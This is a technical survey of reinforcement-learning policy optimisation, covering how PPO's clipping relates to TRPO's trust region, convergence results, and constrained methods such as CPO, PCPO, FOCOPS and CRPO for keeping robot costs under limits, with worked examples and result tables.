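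With several orders of magnitude more samples, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much more closely late in training. The 2015 experiments used 25 to 500 times as much data per update as the later standard of 2,000 samples, which may partly explain why their agents improved steadily. The agents in the 2018 experiments also kept improving overall despite the poor estimates, and Ilyas and colleagues could not fully explain why.

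### PPO: clipping instead of a constraint

TRPO is fairly complicated to implement, and it doesn't suit networks that contain random noise or that share weights between the policy and the value function. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which drops the constraint and changes the objective. Let w = π′(a|s)/π(a|s) be the ratio of the new probability of an action to the old one. PPO maximises the average, over the sampled states and actions, of

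min( w·A(s,a), clip(w, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A(s,a) )

The function "clip" replaces any w outside the range from 1 − c to 1 + c with the nearer end of the range, and c is usually 0.2. With that value, the objective stops increasing once the ratio rises above 1.2 for an action with a positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 for one with a negative advantage. If a ratio has moved the wrong way, for example because a good action has become much less likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient can still correct the mistake. PPO needs no Fisher matrix, and it makes several passes of ordinary gradient ascent over each batch of data.

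Suppose an operator works fast half the time and fast work has a positive advantage. The incentive to work fast more often disappears when the share of fast work reaches 60%, at a KL divergence of about 0.02. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues plotted PPO's first update on a hopping task and also found a divergence of about 0.02.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared the objectives on seven simulated robots, with three runs on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with c = 0.2 scored 0.82. A KL penalty scored between 0.62 and 0.72 with fixed coefficients, and up to 0.74 when the algorithm adjusted the coefficient to reach a target KL divergence. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39, mainly because of a very bad result on one robot. PPO also beat a tuned version of TRPO on almost all the robots.

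### Whether clipping keeps policies close

Clipping removes the incentive to move a sampled action's ratio further outside the clipping range, but nothing pulls the ratio back. It also treats each sampled action separately. For example, if an operator works fast 1% of the time, the samples of fast work stop contributing to the gradient when that share reaches 1.2%. The samples of careful work have a slightly negative advantage and keep pushing its ratio down until it reaches 0.8. By then the operator works fast 21% of the time, the ratio for fast work is about 21, far above the limit of 1.2, and the KL divergence is 0.19. The gradient from careful work alone is a hundredth of the original, so a short update might not reach 21%, but the clipped objective is higher there than at 1.2%.

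Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved more generally, in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, that with three or more actions the KL divergence can be infinite even when the sampled action's ratio stays within the limits, because the probability of another action can fall to zero. They also found ratios above 4 on almost all their test tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2. The main reason is that samples share the network's weights, so an update that helps one sample also changes the ratios of others. Over a million samples, the overall gradient pushed ratios already outside the range further out in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task.

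Their alternative, Truly PPO, adds a penalty once the KL divergence passes a threshold, so that the objective pulls the policy back. They report better scores and faster learning than with PPO. They also prove monotonic improvement for a version that uses the maximum KL divergence, but the proof requires the full theoretical penalty coefficient and a threshold no larger than the KL divergence of the step prescribed by the TRPO theorem. At γ = 0.99 the threshold must therefore be below 0.000013, which makes the guarantee impractical for the same reason as TRPO's.

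In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tracked the largest probability ratios and the average KL divergence while training a simulated humanoid. PPO's largest ratios consistently exceeded the clipping limit, but its average KL divergence stayed within 0.07, the limit they set for TRPO on the same task. The CPO bound depends on the average distance, so by that measure PPO stayed about as close to its previous policy as TRPO did. Engstrom and colleagues doubt that clipping is the reason. Every ratio is 1 at the start of each update, so the first gradient step is the same with or without clipping, and the steepness of the surrogate determines its size. They argue that how close the policies stay depends heavily on the method used to optimise the objective.

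They then separated PPO's objective from the extras in its standard code, which include reward scaling, a particular way of initialising the network and a gradually falling learning rate. Each entry in the table is the average reward over at least 80 trained agents.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
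| PPO without the extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with the extras but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Without the extras, TRPO and PPO differ by less than 100 points on each task. Adding the extras raises the scores by 132 to 557 points. Much of PPO's apparent advantage over TRPO therefore came from the extras rather than from clipping, and on the humanoid TRPO does better than PPO once both have them. The extras also change how PPO's trust region behaves. Without them, the average KL divergence between successive policies on the humanoid rose during training, but with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell. The tuned trust regions were much larger than in 2015. The best δ for plain TRPO was between 0.04 and 0.13, and at those values the worst-case bound permits falls of 2,800 to 5,000 when ε′ = 1.

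The last row seems to contradict the score of −0.39 in the 2017 comparison, and one likely reason is the learning rate. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues removed clipping and kept most other settings the same, whereas Engstrom and colleagues tuned the unclipped version separately and used policy learning rates five to seven and a half times lower than for PPO. Lower learning rates also keep successive policies close together. The table also omits the robot that made the 2017 score negative. Wang and colleagues still regard clipping as essential for stable training, even though it does not strictly limit how far the policy moves. The evidence fits the view that PPO needs some limit on its updates, which clipping can provide with less tuning.

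Recent theory has moved away from the idea that PPO inherits TRPO's guarantee. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, call the connection heuristic and analyse PPO as gradient ascent that reuses its data. They prove that the error in PPO's gradient is at most proportional to the distance between the current weights and those that collected the data. For exact gradients, C batches, K steps per batch and a small enough step size η, the smallest squared gradient of the return during training is then at most

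2Δ/(ηCK) + B·η²K²

where Δ is the initial distance from the best attainable return and B is a constant. Reusing the data more often shrinks the first term but increases the second. The result assumes bounded rewards and a smooth policy, and it clips ratios on both sides whatever the sign of the advantage, which PPO does not do.

Other recent proofs also rely on something other than clipping to limit changes to the policy. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) assumes that the KL divergence is controlled. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), a KL penalty keeps the ratios so close to 1 that clipping never takes effect, and the proof of global optimality relies on this. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), however, allows active clipping in a variant of PPO for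 control problems with exact expectations. There, clipping adds only a second-order error near the current policy, and the smallest squared gradient shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates.

### Reaching the best policy

A policy can be poor even when its gradient is zero. In the 50-state chain that Kakade and Langford describe, an agent that has never reached the goal receives no signal to change its policy. Convergence to the best policy requires further assumptions, which *Adaptive Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2020) sets out for a close relative of TRPO.

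Their method uses a KL penalty weighted by how often the current policy visits each state, as in TRPO's average. The surrogate has the same weights, so they cancel and the problem splits into a separate one for each state. With exact values, the solution is

π′(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( t·Q(s,a) )

where t is a step size that shrinks as training proceeds. Good actions gain probability and bad ones lose it, at a rate that depends on their values. After N updates, the shortfall from the best return is at most a constant times R/((1 − γ)²√N), where R is the largest reward. At γ = 0.99 and R = 1 this is 10,000/√N if we ignore the constant, so coming within 1 of the best return, on a scale of 0 to 100, could take a hundred million updates. Adding a bonus for randomness to the rewards improves the rate to 1/N, but the algorithm then converges to the best policy for the altered rewards, which may not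 be the best for the original ones.

The analysis covers discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, and the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state and action. The sampled version also needs a way to restart runs from a chosen distribution ν over states. Its final error grows with the largest ratio, across states, of the best policy's visit frequency to ν. If ν leaves out a state that the best policy visits, this ratio is infinite and the guarantee gives no finite bound on the error. The ratio is at most 50 if ν is uniform over the 50 states of Kakade and Langford's chain. The proof doesn't need ergodicity because the restarts ensure that the data cover the important states.

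Neither monotonic improvement nor global convergence implies the other. Shani and colleagues prove a guarantee for the sampled version that concerns the best policy found so far, and individual updates may lower the return. They argue that this casts doubt on whether policy search needs guaranteed improvement at all. Their method reaches the same error as conservative policy iteration, and its bound on the number of samples grows as 1/(1 − γ)³ instead of 1/(1 − γ)⁵. Their argument is reasonable for training in a simulator, where a bad intermediate policy only wastes time, but on a physical robot such a policy can do damage.

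The method also differs from TRPO as people use it, because it uses a penalty instead of a constraint, reverses the order of the KL divergence, and has no neural network. Liu and colleagues had proved global convergence for a version with neural networks in 2019. According to Shani and colleagues, the number of samples that version needs to reach an error of e is proportional to 1/e⁸, compared with 1/e⁴ for the tabular version. Halving the error would then take 256 times as many samples instead of 16 times as many.

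## Constrained policy optimisation: keeping costs under a limit

A policy can earn a higher return after every update and still do more damage each time, because the return counts only what the reward function measures. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. Achiam (2021) argues in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer cannot tell before training which penalty will produce a given level of safety, and that even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy may allow unsafe ones during training.

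A constrained MDP sets a limit on an expected cost. Let C be a cost function, for example 1 for each step in a dangerous place and 0 elsewhere, and let J_C(π) be the expected discounted sum of these costs under policy π. Achiam and colleagues presented constrained policy optimisation (CPO) as the first policy-search algorithm for constrained MDPs that guarantees near-compliance with the limit at every update and works for any kind of policy, including neural networks.

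### The return bound as a ceiling on costs

The surrogate can err in either direction, and the proof of the averaged bound limits the error on both sides. For rewards, the useful side is the floor under the new return. For costs, it is the ceiling:

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d(s) · [ A_C(s,π′) + 2γε_C/(1 − γ) · TV(s) ]

Here A_C(s,π′) is the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in state s, meaning how much more cost they incur on average than the old policy's actions there, and ε_C is the largest absolute value of A_C(s,π′) over all states. As with returns, the proof does not assume any form of ergodicity.

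Achiam and colleagues first describe an ideal update, which maximises the lower bound on the return while keeping the upper bound on the cost at or below the limit. If the policy doesn't change, the upper bound equals the current policy's cost, J_C(π), so a policy within the limit always has at least one permissible update, which is to stay the same. If the first policy is within the limit, every later one is too, and the return never falls.

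However, the steps would be tiny. Suppose that γ = 0.995, no cost advantage exceeds 1 in size, and the current policy's cost is 1 below its limit. The penalty term can use up this margin once the KL divergence reaches 0.000013 in each state. A policy exactly at its limit can change only if the surrogate cost falls by enough to cover the penalty.

CPO therefore drops both penalties and uses a trust region, as TRPO does. Each update solves

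maximise Σₛ d(s) · A(s,π′)

subject to J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d(s) · A_C(s,π′) ≤ limit, and average KL divergence ≤ δ

A policy that solves this problem has a surrogate cost within the limit, so only the missing penalty can put its true cost above the limit. Since the average TV distance is at most √(δ/2), the worst case is

J_C(π′) ≤ limit + √(2δ) · γε_C/(1 − γ)²

The excess is measured from the limit, not from the previous policy's cost, so violations cannot accumulate across updates as long as each update's optimisation problem has a solution. TRPO's bound on how far the return can fall also holds if the old policy is within the limit.

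Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in their experiments, which gives a permitted excess of about 5,600·ε_C. Their limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. If each step costs either 0 or 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 200, so with a limit of 10 the bound rules out no policy unless ε_C is below about 0.034. Such a small value is hard to ensure, because ε_C can be as high as 0.14 even if the two policies differ by a TV distance of only 0.07 in every state and no cost advantage exceeds 1 in size. That value permits an excess of about 800. Shortening the horizon doesn't solve the problem. At γ = 0.9 the permitted excess is 12.7·ε_C, while the highest possible discounted cost is 10.

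Because CPO's bound on constraint violations is loose, evidence that it stays within cost limits has to come from experiments. *ProSh* (2025) likewise concludes that trust-region methods give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training. As with TRPO, though, a loose bound is not evidence that large violations occur.

### A half-space cutting an ellipsoid

For a neural network, CPO solves an approximate version of the problem. Let x again be the change in the weights, g the gradient of the surrogate return and F the Fisher matrix. Let b be the gradient of the surrogate cost, and let c be the current excess over the limit, J_C(π) − limit, which is negative when the policy is within the limit. The approximate problem is

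maximise gᵀx, subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀFx ≤ δ

The KL condition confines x to an ellipsoid centred on the current weights, and the cost condition confines it to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. CPO looks for the point with the highest predicted return in the part of the ellipsoid that lies within that half-space.

Suppose a policy has two weights, scaled so that F is the identity matrix. With δ = 0.01, the ellipsoid is a disc of radius 0.141. Let g = (4, 3) and b = (10, 0), so that increasing the first weight raises both reward and cost, while the second weight affects only reward. The boundary of the cost constraint is then a vertical line, and its distance from the disc's centre is a tenth of the gap between the current cost and the limit. The table shows the four possible cases.

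| Current cost | Permitted part of the disc | Step x | Predicted change in cost | Predicted change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 below the limit | All of it | (0.113, 0.085) | +1.13 | +0.71 |
| 0.5 below | The part left of a line at 0.05 | (0.05, 0.132) | +0.50 | +0.60 |
| 1 above | The part left of a line at −0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1) | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| 2 above | None | (−0.141, 0) | −1.41 | −0.57 |

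In the first row, the line misses the disc, and CPO takes the ordinary TRPO step. In the second, that step would exceed the limit, so CPO uses exactly the remaining allowance of 0.5 and gives up 16% of the predicted gain. In the third, the policy already exceeds the limit but can return to it in one step, with a small loss of reward. In the last, no step inside the disc meets the limit.

With thousands of weights, CPO solves the dual problem, which has one unknown for each condition instead of one for each weight. These unknowns are Lagrange multipliers, λ for the trust region and ν for the cost limit. Given both, the best step is

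x = F⁻¹(g − νb)/λ

With one cost limit, the multipliers have exact formulas. Write q = gᵀF⁻¹g, r = gᵀF⁻¹b and s = bᵀF⁻¹b. If the TRPO step already satisfies the cost condition, ν is zero. Otherwise, if the boundary cuts the ellipsoid,

λ = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s) ) and ν = (r + λc)/s

The constraint boundary cuts the trust-region ellipsoid when c²/s is below 2δ. The appendix of the CPO paper has δ instead of 2δ because it defines the trust region without the factor ½.

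Substituting the multipliers splits the step into two parts that are orthogonal under the inner product defined by F. The first part, −(c/s)F⁻¹b, goes to the nearest point on the constraint boundary. The second runs along that boundary in the direction that raises the return fastest, until it reaches the edge of the ellipsoid. In the second row of the table, these parts have lengths 0.05 and 0.132.

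The multiplier ν is also the rate at which the predicted return rises as the cost limit is loosened. It is 0.29 in the second row, so loosening the limit slightly would raise the predicted return by 0.29 per unit of cost. CPO uses the conjugate gradient method to find F⁻¹g and F⁻¹b, so it needs roughly one more such calculation than TRPO.

### Recovery, line search and a safety margin

When the whole trust region is on the wrong side of the boundary, CPO ignores the reward and takes the longest step allowed in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest:

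x = −√(2δ/s) · F⁻¹b

Achiam and colleagues justify this recovery step by noting that the ordinary CPO step approaches it as the permitted part of the ellipsoid shrinks to a single point. In the last row of the table, a recovery step leaves the policy's cost 0.59 above the limit, so the policy needs a second update to comply. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) lists recovery steps as a weakness of CPO, because approximation errors make them necessary and they may not work well in practice.

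As in TRPO, a line search then checks the proposed step against the surrogates themselves. The CPO code in OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, tries up to 20 step lengths, each a fifth shorter than the last, and leaves the policy unchanged if they all fail. It accepts a step only if the KL divergence does not exceed δ. For a policy within its limit, the surrogate return must also not fall, and the surrogate cost may rise only by the remaining margin. For a policy over its limit, the code drops the test on the return and requires that the surrogate cost does not rise, so an accepted step can leave the policy over its limit.

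Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin, which they call cost shaping. CPO limits an inflated cost

C⁺ = C + Δ

where Δ is never negative. In their experiments, Δ is the predicted probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task. A small neural network makes this prediction and learns from new data at each iteration. Because C⁺ is at least as large as C, a policy that keeps the shaped cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. Shaping also gives the algorithm a warning before the agent reaches an unsafe state, where the original cost would jump from 0 to 1. The margin depends on the predictor, though. If it overlooks a danger, Δ is close to zero there and adds almost no protection.

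### A fresh price at every update

The older approach to constrained problems also puts a price ν on cost, but adjusts it gradually. Primal-dual optimisation alternates between improving the policy for the objective J(π) − ν·J_C(π) and updating the price:

ν ← max( 0, ν + α·(J_C(π) − limit) )

where α is a learning rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this multiplier a learned price of constraint violation. The price rises while the policy is over its limit and falls while it is under.

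This scheme responds slowly to violations. If the agent discovers a high-reward, high-cost behaviour, the multiplier ν starts to rise only after the cost has exceeded the limit, and it may take many updates to become large enough. It can then stay high for some time after the cost has fallen, which makes the policy needlessly cautious. Only the policy at convergence is sure to satisfy the limit. CPO instead computes ν from scratch at each update, using the current excess and gradients, so ν can jump as soon as the estimates change.

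Recent work confirms that primal-dual methods are hard to stabilise. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier. *LOCU* (2026) reports that training is sensitive to the initial multiplier and to the relative step sizes of the policy and multiplier updates. CPO needs neither setting, but its multiplier is only as accurate as its estimates of c, g and b.

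### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent is rewarded for running around a large circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a central strip. The strip's edges are 2.5 or 3 units from the centre, and the circle's radius is 10 or 15. In Gather, the agent receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

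The agents were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. The experiments covered every combination of agent and task except the humanoid on Gather. The policies were neural networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The results are averages over five training runs for the point mass and ten for the others. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it, assuming that no episode ends early.

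| Experiment | Cost limit | Steps per update | Steps per episode | Episodes per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50,000 | 50–65 | 770–1,000 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 100,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 50,000 | 15 | 3,300 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 100,000 | 500 | 200 |

TRPO, which ignored the costs, broke the limit in all five experiments, so the limits restricted the best behaviour. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five, and almost exactly at it in the two point-mass experiments. Those two had the most episodes per update, which may partly explain this.

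The primal-dual method used the same kind of trust-region step as CPO, so the comparison is a fairly direct test of how each method sets the penalty weight on cost. The primal-dual method usually reached a policy within the limit by the end, but it often exceeded the limit or overcorrected during training. In Ant-Circle, the cost was near the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost spiked. Starting with a very high penalty weight of 1,000 prevented violations for the point mass but could substantially reduce the return.

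These results favour CPO, although Achiam and colleagues tried only two learning rates for the primal-dual method's Lagrange multiplier, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported the better one. Achiam later wrote that the comparison suggests an edge for CPO but that the story is "complicated". CPO's limits became clear on Safety Gym, a 2019 benchmark.

A separate test on Ant-Circle compared CPO with a fixed-penalty method, in which TRPO maximised reward minus a constant multiple of the shaped cost. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the ant pursued reward and incurred very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. A usable coefficient, if one exists, would probably lie between these values, and a designer would have to find it by repeated training. This supports Achiam's first objection to penalties, though only on one task.

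The plots in the main comparison show the shaped cost in every experiment except Point-Gather, which did not use shaping. Since the true cost cannot exceed the shaped cost, an average shaped cost at the limit means an average true cost at or below it. But a spike above the limit in the primal-dual method's curve may not mean that the true cost exceeded the limit. The plots therefore show which method controls its target better, but not how often either method's true cost exceeded the limit.

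Achiam and colleagues plotted the true cost in a separate test, for the ant only. Without shaping, CPO nearly satisfied the limit in both tasks, and shaping made up for almost all of the remaining error. These curves are also averages over training runs, so an average within the limit could include runs that exceeded it.

### Gaps in the guarantee

The ideal update needs to start from a policy within the limit, and an untrained network may not satisfy it. CPO's violation bound can hold even when the current policy is over the limit, but only if some policy in the trust region satisfies the surrogate condition. During a recovery there is no such policy, so the bound does not apply. CPO's theory also does not bound the number of recovery steps a policy may need or the harm it does during them.

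The bound also leaves out sampling error, which in practice affects c directly. If bomb collections are rare and independent, the standard error of the estimated cost at the limit is about 5% of the limit in Point-Gather and 16% in Ant-Gather. The gradients have errors too. To estimate advantages, Achiam and colleagues used a method with a parameter between 0 and 1 that trades noise against bias. For the ant and the humanoid, setting this parameter to 1 for costs made the estimated cost gradient much too large, and CPO took unsafe steps. They found by trial that 0.5 worked best, with 0.92 nearly as good. CPO removes the need to tune a penalty, but its safety can still depend on other settings that do not appear in the theorem. ε_C, like ε′ in the return bound, also cannot be determined from the data.

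Software may also apply the limit to a different quantity than the theorem does. OmniSafe compares the limit with the average total cost of an episode. It predicts how an update will change the cost from the average cost advantage per step, but leaves out the factor 1/(1 − γ) in CPO's surrogate. At γ = 0.99, this makes the predicted change a hundred times smaller. Costs over a fixed number of steps are also hard to predict. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) reports that an earlier estimation method misjudged them by more than 100% on a simple task.

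Even a perfectly enforced limit restricts only the average cost across runs. For example, with γ = 0.995, a limit of 10 and a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, a policy complies if 19 endless runs out of 20 are completely safe and the other is unsafe at every step. The unsafe run has a discounted cost of 200, which makes the average 10. Discounting also shrinks later costs, so a cost at step 1,000, the length of a humanoid episode, counts only 0.7% as much as an immediate one.

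Other kinds of limit address harm in a single run more directly. Achiam mentions limits on the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold, and limits on conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst runs (a chosen fraction of all runs). *TRC* (2023) combines a limit on conditional value at risk with a trust region. For the policy that is unsafe in one run out of 20, the average cost over the worst 5% of runs is 200, so limiting that average to 10 would rule the policy out.

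## Later constrained methods and how often they break their limits

Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI released Safety Gym, an early broad test of constrained methods, in 2019. In its simulated tasks a robot must, for example, reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The three combined PPO and TRPO with a gradually adjusted penalty for unsafe behaviour, the primal-dual approach of the previous section. Researchers usually call these versions PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. According to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, the Lagrangian methods earned more reward than CPO on several tasks. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) also cites the 2019 results as evidence that simpler methods can match or beat trust-region methods that need the Fisher matrix.

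Higher reward is weak evidence for a constrained method if its policy breaks the limit. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* reports results for six walking and swimming robots with a speed limit, averaged over ten seeds (independent training runs). TRPO-Lagrangian achieved higher reward than CPO on five of the six robots, but on three of those five its average cost was 5% to 17% over the limit. Of the four methods tested, only CPO kept its average cost within the limit on all six robots.

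There is still good reason to prefer a Lagrangian method, because it eventually corrects a steady error in the cost, whatever the cause. Suppose each update raises the cost by 3 more than CPO predicts. If the limit is 25, CPO aims for 25 but reaches 28, and the same happens at the next update. A Lagrangian method keeps increasing its multiplier while the measured cost is above 25, which pushes the cost back towards the limit. It also needs no Fisher matrix. However, the multiplier responds with a delay, so the cost can swing above and below the limit.

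### Projecting after the reward step

CPO handles reward, cost and distance in a single optimisation. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split it in two. Their method, PCPO, first takes the ordinary TRPO step x₀ and ignores the cost. If the linear prediction then puts the cost over the limit, PCPO moves to the nearest point that satisfies it:

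x = x₀ − max( 0, (c + bᵀx₀) / (bᵀK⁻¹b) ) · K⁻¹b

As before, c is the current excess over the limit and b is the gradient of the surrogate cost. The matrix K, which defines "nearest", is the Fisher matrix F for KL divergence or the identity matrix for ordinary distance between weights.

In the two-weight example from the previous section, the TRPO step is (0.113, 0.085). If the policy is 0.5 below its limit, PCPO pulls the first weight back to 0.05 and leaves the second alone, for a predicted gain of 0.45. CPO's predicted gain is 0.60, because it uses the rest of the trust region to move the second weight further. PCPO does better when the policy is far over its limit. If the policy is 2 above, CPO's recovery step leaves it 0.59 above, whereas PCPO's step of (−0.2, 0.085) is predicted to bring it exactly to the limit. But that step has a KL divergence of 0.024, well outside the trust region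 of 0.01.

For updates that start within the limit, Yang and colleagues prove the same worst-case bounds as CPO. For updates that start above it, where CPO's theorem may not apply, they replace δ in the bounds with δ + c²/(2bᵀF⁻¹b). In the example the new value is 0.03, which makes the permitted excess 1.7 times as large. The bounds cover every update, but they assume exact advantages, projection by KL divergence and a convex set of permitted policies.

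Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on Gather, Circle and two traffic-control tasks, with five runs each. They report an average of 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and about 15% more reward. Belouadah and colleagues later found less favourable results, using a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. On an ant robot, PCPO earned a reward of 1,729, against 3,056 for CPO, at similar costs. On the navigation task PointGoal, both methods exceeded the limit, with costs of 27.1 and 26.9.

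### Solving for the policy before the network

FOCOPS, the method that *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* introduces, solves CPO's problem over all possible policies instead of only those a given network can represent. The solution has a simple form:

π*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( (A(s,a) − ν·A_C(s,a)) / λ )

Here ν is the weight on cost, and a larger λ makes the policy change less. Suppose the machine operator works fast half the time, and that fast work has an advantage of 1 in both reward and cost, while careful work has −1 in both. With λ = 1.5, the share of fast work rises to 79% if ν = 0 and to 66% if ν = 0.5, but stays at 50% if ν = 1. FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate π* in the states the data cover.

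If the current policy is within the limit, CPO's bound on violations applies to π* at every update, but not to the network's approximation of π*, which is the policy that runs. Computing the exact multipliers takes too much computation for large problems, so FOCOPS keeps λ fixed and adjusts ν gradually from the measured cost. This makes it, in practice, a Lagrangian method with a KL penalty. It earned the most reward on five of the six speed-limit tasks, and its average cost was never more than about 3% over the limit.

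### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) does not use a Lagrange multiplier. If every estimated cost is within its limit plus a small tolerance η, CRPO takes a step that raises the reward. Otherwise it takes a step that lowers one of the costs that are too high. Any policy-search method can supply the steps.

Their main theorem is about a policy drawn at random, after T updates, from those at which CRPO took a reward step. With high probability, both its expected shortfall from the best permitted return and its expected excess cost are at most a constant times

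√n / ( (1 − γ)^1.5 · √T )

where n is the number of state–action pairs. With γ = 0.99 and n = 100, this is 10,000/√T, as slow as the rate for Shani and colleagues' tabular method. The cost half of the result is fairly easy to obtain. CRPO takes a reward step only when the estimated cost is within η of the limit, so every policy in the draw nearly complies already. The theorem does not limit the cost of the other policies, which also run during training.

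CRPO's theorem requires a tabular policy, natural-gradient steps and ergodicity. The ergodicity assumption comes in because CRPO learns its value estimates from states drawn from the policy's stationary distribution, which Xu and colleagues define for ergodic chains. CPO's theorem assumes the true advantages are known, so it doesn't need ergodicity for this purpose. A guarantee in the discounted setting can therefore require ergodicity once it accounts for how the values are learned.

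A second theorem covers two-layer neural networks and adds an error that scales as the network's width to the power −1/8, so halving this error requires a network 256 times as wide. In experiments on two small control tasks, with two cost limits each and ten random seeds, CRPO kept costs close to their limits, while a primal-dual method overshot or overcorrected.

### A distance that grows near the limit

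Milosevic, Müller and Scherf proposed C-TRPO in 2024. As Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, describe it, C-TRPO adds a barrier term to the KL divergence so that the trust region contains only safe policies. A logarithmic barrier shows how this can work. Let m be the current margin below the limit and m′ the margin after the update, and add to the KL divergence the term

m′/m − 1 − ln( m′/m )

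This term is zero if the margin does not change, and it grows without bound as m′ approaches zero. With δ = 0.01, no update could use up more than 13.5% of the remaining margin. A policy that started within its limit would therefore stay within it after every update, provided the algorithm had access to the true cost of each candidate.

An algorithm has only estimates of these costs, so the policy can still exceed its limit. When it does, C-TRPO takes recovery steps that aim only to reduce cost, as CPO does. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, C-TRPO's cost exceeded the limit of 25 on three of nine tasks, and reached 34.8 on a task in which a car must press the correct button.

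### Why limits break

CPO's theorem accounts for the shift in state visits between the old policy and the new one, but costs can also exceed their limits for three reasons it doesn't cover.

One possible cause is linearisation. CPO and PCPO approximate the surrogate cost as linear in the network's weights, and the error grows with the square of the step length. Yang and colleagues used δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of the usual value, which makes steps about ten times shorter and this error about a hundred times smaller. FOCOPS does not linearise the cost, yet its cost on PointGoal was 30.8, higher than CPO's 26.9. FOCOPS also updates the Lagrange multiplier differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of linearisation, but avoiding linearisation was clearly not enough.

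Sampling error can be large even with thousands of steps of data. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) trained five CPO policies on PointGoal and ran 100 test episodes with each. The average cost was 19.4, with a standard deviation of 41.4. Wagner and colleagues collect 20 episodes of 1,000 steps per update on similar tasks. With that much variation, the average cost of 20 episodes has a standard error of about 9, over a third of the usual limit of 25.

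Cost estimates can also be biased. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared learned cost values with averages over 1,000 episodes and found that both CPO and a Lagrangian method consistently underestimated costs. Choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost favours actions whose costs the network has underestimated. For example, if two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, the lower estimate averages 9.5.

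Their remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states in a memory and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. The worst-case bound is CPO's, minus the expected discounted sum I of these extra costs:

J_C(π′) ≤ limit − I + √(2δ)·γε_C/(1 − γ)²

The bound applies to each update that solves the constrained problem, and it assumes accurate cost advantages. Gao and colleagues also prove that the cost estimates converge to the correct values if the problem is finite, the values are stored in a table, and every state and action is visited infinitely often. But the rule that ensures convergence shrinks the weight on the extra cost towards zero, so the added safety margin I disappears too. In tests with a limit of 25 and six seeds, MICE reduced violations on navigation tasks. On simulated robots with a speed limit, it matched two methods designed for zero violations and earned more reward. Its estimation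 error approached zero. Adding a constant to the cost estimates worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

The remaining reason is that a limit on the average cost allows individual episodes to exceed it. On PointGoal, CPO's average cost of 19.4 is within the limit of 25, but the standard deviation is twice the average. Since costs cannot be negative, this means that a minority of episodes had very high costs.

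### Limits on single runs

A designer can limit the average cost, limit the probability of a high cost, or forbid any cost. The table applies four tests to three policies. The Cantelli test, explained below, is a stricter substitute for the limit on probability.

| Policy | Average at most 10 | At most 2% of runs above 10 | Cantelli test for the 2% limit | No cost in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
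| Every run costs 9 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 1 run in 20 costs 200, the rest nothing | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 1 run in 100 costs 200, the rest nothing | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |

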